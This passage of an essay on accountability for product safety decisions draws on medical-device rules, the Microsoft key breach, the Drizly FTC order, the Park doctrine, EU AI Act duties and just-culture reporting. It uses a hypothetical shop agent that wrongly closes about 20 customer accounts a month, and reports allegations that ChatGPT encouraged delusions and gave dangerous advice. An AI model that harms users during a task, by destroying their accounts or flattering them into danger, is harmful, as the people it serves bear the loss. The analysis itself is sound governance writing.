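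These figures are a good reason to review changes as carefully as new products, but much weaker evidence that such reviews work. The FDA did not report how many software changes went smoothly, so nobody can calculate how risky a typical change was. Most of the recalls also came before design controls took effect in 1997. To show that the controls helped, researchers would need to compare the failure rates of similar devices before and after that date, and account for the large increase in device software over the same period.

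*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study in JAMA Health Forum, covered 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Companies had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many of the recalled devices had no reported testing on patients. Most AI devices reach the US market by a route similar to the one the Therac-25 took. It usually does not require testing on patients, because the company only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

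The recall of 60 devices, about 6% of the total, does not prove either that the system fails or that it catches problems early. A recall means that something went wrong before the sale and that somebody noticed afterwards. Without any rules, the same products might have had more faults and fewer recalls. Somebody also has to report a problem before a company can recall anything. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study from the 1980s, which found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Reporting rules have become stricter since then, so a rise in recalls could mean only that hospitals report more.

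The comparison between the two Therac machines may still be the clearest evidence that a safeguard prevented harm. Both had the same software error, but it killed patients only on the machine without the protective circuits. This strongly supports backing up software with hardware safeguards. It doesn't show how much the documents and design reviews help, though they are supposed to lead companies to choose safeguards like this one.

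England's planned revision could provide better evidence if NHS organisations come into compliance at different times. Researchers could then compare patient injuries from digital tools before and after each organisation complies. They would have to look for injuries the same way everywhere, because an organisation with a new safety officer will probably report more at first.

### A pump has an intended use, but what is a chatbot for?

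The most serious objection to copying the device rules is that the maker of a general chatbot cannot list every use, let alone estimate the risk of each. The pump company could start its analysis because it knew what the pump was for, but a chatbot may help one person fix a spreadsheet and advise another to stop taking a medicine. Chatbots can also change faster: a pump may keep the same software for months, while a chatbot's maker can alter its behaviour for millions of people in an afternoon. NHS England acknowledges that its standards do not deal adequately with AI, and lists the move to continuous development among its reasons for revising them.

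The objection is weaker for uses the maker already knows about. People ask chatbots for medical advice and emotional support whatever the terms of service say, so these uses are as predictable as the nurse's typing error. A company could list the 50 most common uses of its chatbot, pick out those where a bad answer could seriously hurt someone, and work through them as the pump company did. Doing this would have given OpenAI a reason to test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, since people in distress can be expected to use chatbots. This method would still miss rare uses, some of which can be very harmful.

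Many AI products have a much narrower purpose. The shop's agent answers logged-in customers' questions about their own orders, gives refunds and closes accounts. That one sentence is enough to state its intended use. ISO 14971 also allows for use outside medicine, and it counts data as property that a product can damage, so an agent that deleted a customer's receipts would have caused harm. This makes the standard a better fit for the shop than ISO/IEC's general guide might suggest.

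The shop's agent still differs from a pump because the shop does not control the model inside it. If the model's developer replaces it with a new version, the shop's earlier tests may no longer apply. The shop could stay on a fixed version for as long as the developer offers one, and repeat its tests before moving to the next. The shop can also use IEC 62304's assumption that software will fail. It can't work out the probability that a language model will misread "I'm done with you" as a request to close an account, but it can assume that this will happen eventually and make sure that the customer can get the account back.

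A company can update a product often and still control the changes. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 explains how makers of AI devices can have a set of future changes approved in advance. The maker describes what it expects to change, how it will test each change and what result is good enough. It can then make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan needs a fresh review. Similarly, the shop's owner could let the product manager reword the agent's replies at any time, but require an outside reviewer for any change to what the agent can do with money or accounts. The reviewer would then have seen the change that merges duplicate accounts.

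### The price of going slower

Device rules are expensive, and delay can also hurt people. After the Tyler accidents, AECL took more than two years and five revisions to complete its corrections to the Therac-25, including a full safety analysis. For about six months of 1987, the US and Canadian regulators told hospitals not to use the machine for routine treatment. This protected patients from another overdose but also deprived clinics of a cancer treatment. Leveson and Turner say that engineering alone cannot settle when to stop using a machine. They also warn that strict standards can hold back progress, and that some companies do no more for safety than the standards demand.

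As with launch reviews, a company can save a great deal of effort by doing the full analysis only for the few changes that could do serious harm. ISO's guidance supports this, since it says the detail of a risk plan should match the level of risk.

That saving depends on somebody recognising those few changes, and the questionnaires that larger companies use to sort launches have the same weakness. A fixed rule would help at the shop, such as requiring a full analysis of any change that touches the refund or account systems, because an engineer can check that from the code. The rule would occasionally waste several days on a harmless change. The shop would have to decide whether that is worth it, and the customers who would lose their accounts if it chose wrongly have no say.

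## Who answers when a product decision causes harm?

Customers have no say in how carefully the shop reviews its agent, but they can complain when the agent closes their accounts, and a few may sue. Someone at the shop then has to answer for what happened, and the easiest person to name is the engineer who gave the agent the tool for closing accounts.

### Task, authority and consequences

"Responsible" can mean that someone has the task of making a product safe, has the authority to stop it if it isn't, or bears the consequences if it hurts someone. At the shop, the engineer builds the tool, the product manager decides when it goes live, and the owner pays any compensation. Customers also bear consequences, without having the task or the authority.

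Suppose the owner announces that the engineer is "responsible for account safety" and will lose part of a bonus for every wrongful closure. Building narrower access to the account system would still take a week, and the product manager would still decide whether to spend it, so the agent would go on closing about 20 accounts a month that customers wanted to keep. Replacing the engineer wouldn't change this, because the new one would have the same tool.

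Threatening the engineer's bonus might make the engineer try harder, which could prevent some mistakes. But an engineer without safety training might waste the extra effort on rewording the system prompt. The threat also gives the engineer a reason to log less, so that nobody can trace a closure back to a decision. Letting the engineer hold the release would help more, if the engineer knew when to do it.

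Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, though they had little control over it. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator in the car had been looking at her phone, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

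The operator could have braked, so she bore some of the blame. But her job was to watch the road. Others decided how many people sat in the car and how its software handled emergencies, and punishing her did not change either decision.

### The key that Microsoft stopped replacing

In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a digital secret that proves a login is genuine, to read the email of senior US officials. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, made up of government officials and outside experts, investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

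Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The company used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage and did not prioritize an automatic replacement system. Nothing alerted staff that a key had become too old. A separate flaw let this key, meant only for consumer accounts, open business and government accounts as well.

Stopping the manual key replacements may well have looked like a reliability decision, but it was also a security decision, because an attacker who stole an old key could keep using it. The Cyber Safety Review Board called it a troubling example of the company's decision-making. In its report, the Board didn't say who made the decision or whether anyone formally accepted the risk.

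The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using an alert it had built on a type of log that Microsoft then sold only as a premium service. Microsoft later published a post giving a likely explanation for the theft of the key, realised that it lacked evidence for part of that explanation, and took more than six months to correct the post. When the board finished its work, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

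The board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It wrote that any one of the failings might be understandable, but that together they showed the company's controls, governance and culture had failed. It recommended that the chief executive hold senior officers accountable for a public reform plan, and that Microsoft consider putting security ahead of new features until it had made substantial improvements.

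These findings come from an investigation rather than a court, and the board could not punish anyone. Its finding about culture is partly a judgment made in hindsight. However, the board found that other large cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked, so its standard was not impossible to meet.

### What is security worth to a chief executive?

Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024), published a month after the board's report, committed the company to basing part of its senior leaders' pay on progress with security. Chief executive Satya Nadella also asked the directors to reduce his bonus for that year. They cut it to $5.2 million, about half what he would otherwise have received, according to the company's 2024 proxy statement to shareholders. His total pay still rose to $79.1 million, because most of it was in shares.

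Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* shows how the company carried out the promise the following year. Security became a separate category worth 10% of Nadella's target cash bonus. The independent directors scored him at 140% in that category, out of a possible 200%. His whole bonus was $9.555 million, or 127.4% of its target, which implies a target of $7.5 million and about $1.05 million for security.

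A score of zero would therefore have cost him $1.05 million. His total pay that year was $96.4 million, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026), so about 1% of it depended on the security score. The targets for his share award, by far the largest part of his pay, were all for revenue growth, with an adjustment for shareholder returns. A serious breach could also reduce revenue and the share price, so he has other financial reasons to care about security, but he had those reasons before 2023 too.

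The security score was also a matter of judgment. The directors praised Nadella for devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's security programme, and for "quantifiable progress" on its goals. The number of engineers measures effort, and the statement does not report whether intrusions became rarer or less damaging.

In the next financial year, Nadella's total pay fell by about 6% to $90.6 million. Constantin cites a report by The Information that lower revenue from Xbox content had reduced his cash bonus. A chief executive can still earn a larger bonus in several ways unrelated to security.

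### Staff reviews and training at Microsoft

Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reports that each Microsoft employee now has a "Security Core Priority" tied to their performance review, and that 50,000 have taken part in the company's security academy. Microsoft has reported that engineers' "sentiment around security" rose by nine points after February 2024, but that figure is hard to interpret without the questions or the scale.

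The latest results are from July 2026. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that more than 99% of full-time employees completed mandatory training. That rate is high, but completion was the weakest of the training measures discussed earlier. Some other figures describe changes to Microsoft's systems. Phishing-resistant sign-in methods now protect 99.97% of user-device combinations, and the company has removed 1.4 million unused apps. Default settings stop 83% of its software pipelines, the automated systems that build and release code, from downloading components from unapproved sources.

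Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the programme's objectives have met their targets, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. Microsoft chose the objectives and reports on them itself. Practical 365's *Practical Protection*, an article for people who run Microsoft systems, found it "difficult to say from the outside" whether the programme was working.

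Two of Microsoft's changes, the deputy security chiefs and the central register of risks, address authority more directly than the training does. If a product team wants to postpone a fix, the register could record who agreed and for how long, which would make it harder to block a fix by not acting on it. Microsoft could show whether these changes work by publishing how many fixes were overdue and how often a deputy security chief delayed a release.

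### An order that follows the chief executive

Microsoft's directors decided what consequences its chief executive would face for its security failures, but in the case of Drizly, an online alcohol delivery service, a regulator decided. After a breach in 2020 exposed the personal information of about 2.5 million customers, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against both the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas.

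The FTC alleged that Drizly failed to use appropriate security practices and that Rellas "had the authority to control, or participated in" the conduct. It also alleged that he hired senior executives for areas such as finance and marketing, but none responsible for security. If so, Rellas still had authority over security even though no senior executive was responsible for it. The case settled, so no court ruled on these allegations.

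The order requires Drizly to run a security programme and delete data it does not need. It also requires Rellas to set up a security programme at any future company that collects information from more than 25,000 people, if he is its majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer with security duties. The FTC explained that executives often move between companies "notwithstanding blemishes on their track record". These conditions last for ten years, according to Chakravarty and Zambrano's *Federal Trade Commission Finalizes Order Holding Drizly, LLC and Its CEO Accountable* (2023).

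The order gives Rellas a duty to prevent future breaches but does not fine him. Such a duty is more likely than public criticism to protect customers, but this one will do so only if he takes another job that the order covers.

The FTC approved the final order by four votes to none, but Commissioner Christine Wilson had disagreed with naming Rellas. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, she said she would expect most chief executives of large companies to have "little to no involvement" in practices under investigation. That fairly describes many large companies, but it is a weaker defence for a chief executive who never appointed anyone senior to handle security. The Record's *FTC seeks action against Drizly — and its CEO — for cybersecurity failures* called the personal sanction an unusual step for the agency.

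### Rats in a warehouse: United States v. Park

US food and drug law goes further, and can hold an executive criminally liable for failing to prevent a violation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the agency wrote to Park about Baltimore. When inspectors returned there in 1972, they still found signs of rodents. Park said he had left the problem to dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him, the judge fined him $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975).

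Under this "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, prosecutors must prove that somebody broke the law, that the defendant's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that they failed to do so. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant took part in the violation, knew about it or intended harm. A defendant can argue that they were powerless to prevent the violation, and prosecutors must then disprove this. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison.

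Under the doctrine, the consequences therefore fall on people with authority. At a company the doctrine covered, an executive who could have delayed a release would be a much better target than an engineer who had no power over it.

It reaches makers of medical devices because the same law forbids selling "adulterated" devices, which include devices made in breach of the FDA's quality rules. In the best-known device case, four executives of the manufacturer Synthes pleaded guilty after the company promoted a bone cement for a use the FDA had not authorised and ran unauthorised trials in surgery. Three patients died during operations. In 2011 a judge sent the executives to prison for five to nine months. The government accused them of much more than being in charge, so the case isn't evidence that prosecutors often pursue executives who knew nothing.

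Prosecutors rarely use the doctrine. Other well-known cases involved executives of the drug company Purdue in 2007 and the owners of an egg business whose eggs gave people salmonella. There seems to be no complete public count of cases, so it is hard to estimate an ordinary device executive's risk of prosecution. The doctrine could apply to an AI product that the FDA regulates as a device, but not to the shop's agent.

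### What AI rules require of staff

Few AI rules cover individual managers in this way. They mostly direct companies to train people and define their roles, and several of the most relevant ones are voluntary or do not apply yet.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to give staff sufficient "AI literacy", taking account of what staff already knew and whom the system would affect. The Act defines AI literacy to include awareness of possible harm. But Article 4 set no syllabus or exam, so a company might reasonably have thought that a course on writing prompts was enough. The Act's list of fines also left out Article 4.

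In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that governments and the Commission should encourage this training, instead of requiring companies to provide it. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, then amended the Act. Guides that describe the original Article 4 or treat the Commission's proposal as the final law are therefore out of date. A company needs to check the amended text before deciding what training it must provide to its staff.

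The Act's rules on human oversight are more demanding, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring or education. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority". Article 17 requires the maker to set out the responsibilities of management and other staff.

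Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, which rules out assigning an employee to watch a system they may not switch off. But the rule covers the people who oversee a system in use, not the product manager who decided what it could do. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the new law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

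NIST's AI risk management framework covers product staff more directly. It recommends that companies document roles, train staff in managing AI risks and make executives responsible for decisions about those risks. It also says accountable people should be "empowered", which comes close to requiring authority. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organizations, requires companies that adopt it to assign responsibilities and authority, check that staff are competent and give people a way to report concerns.

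| Provision | What it says about staff | Is it binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | AI literacy | The original wording bound companies; the amended text now decides |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 17 and 26 | Oversight by competent people with authority; defined responsibilities | Law, but the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST framework | Training, documented roles, executive responsibility | No, it is voluntary |
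| ISO/IEC 42001 | Competence, assigned authority, a way to report concerns | No, unless a contract or another rule requires it |

The shop's agent, which answers customers and handles refunds, would probably not count as high-risk. The shop could therefore give its engineer no hazard training and no power to hold a release without breaking any of the oversight rules in the table. By contrast, European device makers must already name someone responsible for compliance, and English makers of health software must have a clinical safety officer.

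### The cases against OpenAI and the FTC's inquiry

General consumer protection law already applies to AI companies, and US authorities have begun to use it. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

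These are still only allegations, even though eight states make them. The states are suing the company over what it told the public and how its product behaved. Some of that behaviour must have depended on ordinary product decisions, such as how the chatbot checks a user's age or when it ends a conversation. If the cases reach trial, internal documents may show who made those decisions and what they knew, but the public may never learn this if the company settles first.

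The FTC's inquiry is at an earlier stage. According to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026), the agency confirmed in October that it was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

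An executive who has to testify about a product decision may be only a witness and never be accused of anything. But the Drizly order shows that the FTC can seek an order against an executive personally. To do so over an AI product decision, it would have to connect the executive to the practices in question, so a clear record of who approved each launch would matter a great deal. That record could also protect a junior engineer whose warning a manager had overruled.

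### Does accountability change what people do?

No study described here shows that holding executives or product staff accountable makes AI products safer. Microsoft changed its pay, reviews, training and systems at about the same time, so its results do not show the effect of each change separately. The survey of product managers found more responsible practices where leaders had committed to them, but it could not show whether the commitment or the practices came first.

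*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of psychological research, found that people tend to think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It helps if that audience cares about how they reached the decision, not just the outcome. People who learn of the audience only after deciding are more likely to defend what they have already done, and those who know what the audience wants tend to agree with it.

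Much of this research was done in laboratories, often with students, under less pressure than a product manager faces, but it suggests that the timing of a review matters. A product manager who must explain the account-closing tool to an outside reviewer before launch has a reason to look for problems. If the manager must instead explain it to the owner, knowing the owner wants the queue cleared by Friday, the incentive is to find arguments for launching.

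### Will people stop reporting problems?

Critics of personal liability argue that people who fear punishment will hide their mistakes. An engineer who notices that an AI agent has closed the wrong account may quietly fix the error, so the company will not learn that the same thing could happen to other customers. Managers may avoid writing down their doubts in case a lawyer reads them later.

Danish aviation offers some support for this objection. A law passed in 2001 protected air traffic controllers from punishment when they reported incidents. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (GAIN, 2004), by a group of aviation safety specialists, says that the air traffic service received 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the year after. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection cannot explain the whole increase. But an increase this large suggests that controllers had previously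 left most incidents unreported.

The objection is strongest when the person who could report a problem would also suffer for it, as with the shop's engineer, whose bonus shrinks with each wrongful closure. It is weaker for senior executives, who usually depend on others to report problems. Under the Park doctrine, ignorance alone does not protect executives from liability, so they have a reason to ask subordinates for bad news. A law that punishes only executives who knew about a problem gives them a reason not to ask. But even under the Park doctrine, a frightened executive may pressure staff to keep quiet.

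Authorities can also punish concealment separately from the original mistake. In 2022 a US jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing an FTC investigation by hiding a data breach. His crime was covering up the breach, not failing to prevent it, though some security managers worried that the case would make them scapegoats for breaches.

The shop could apply the same distinction without waiting for a law. It could promise that nobody will lose pay for reporting a wrongful closure within a day, and discipline anyone who hides one. The owner would also have to sign for any known risk the shop decided to leave in place, such as the agent's full access to accounts. The engineer could then report the 20 closures a month without losing pay, and the owner would have to decide whether preventing them was worth a week's work.
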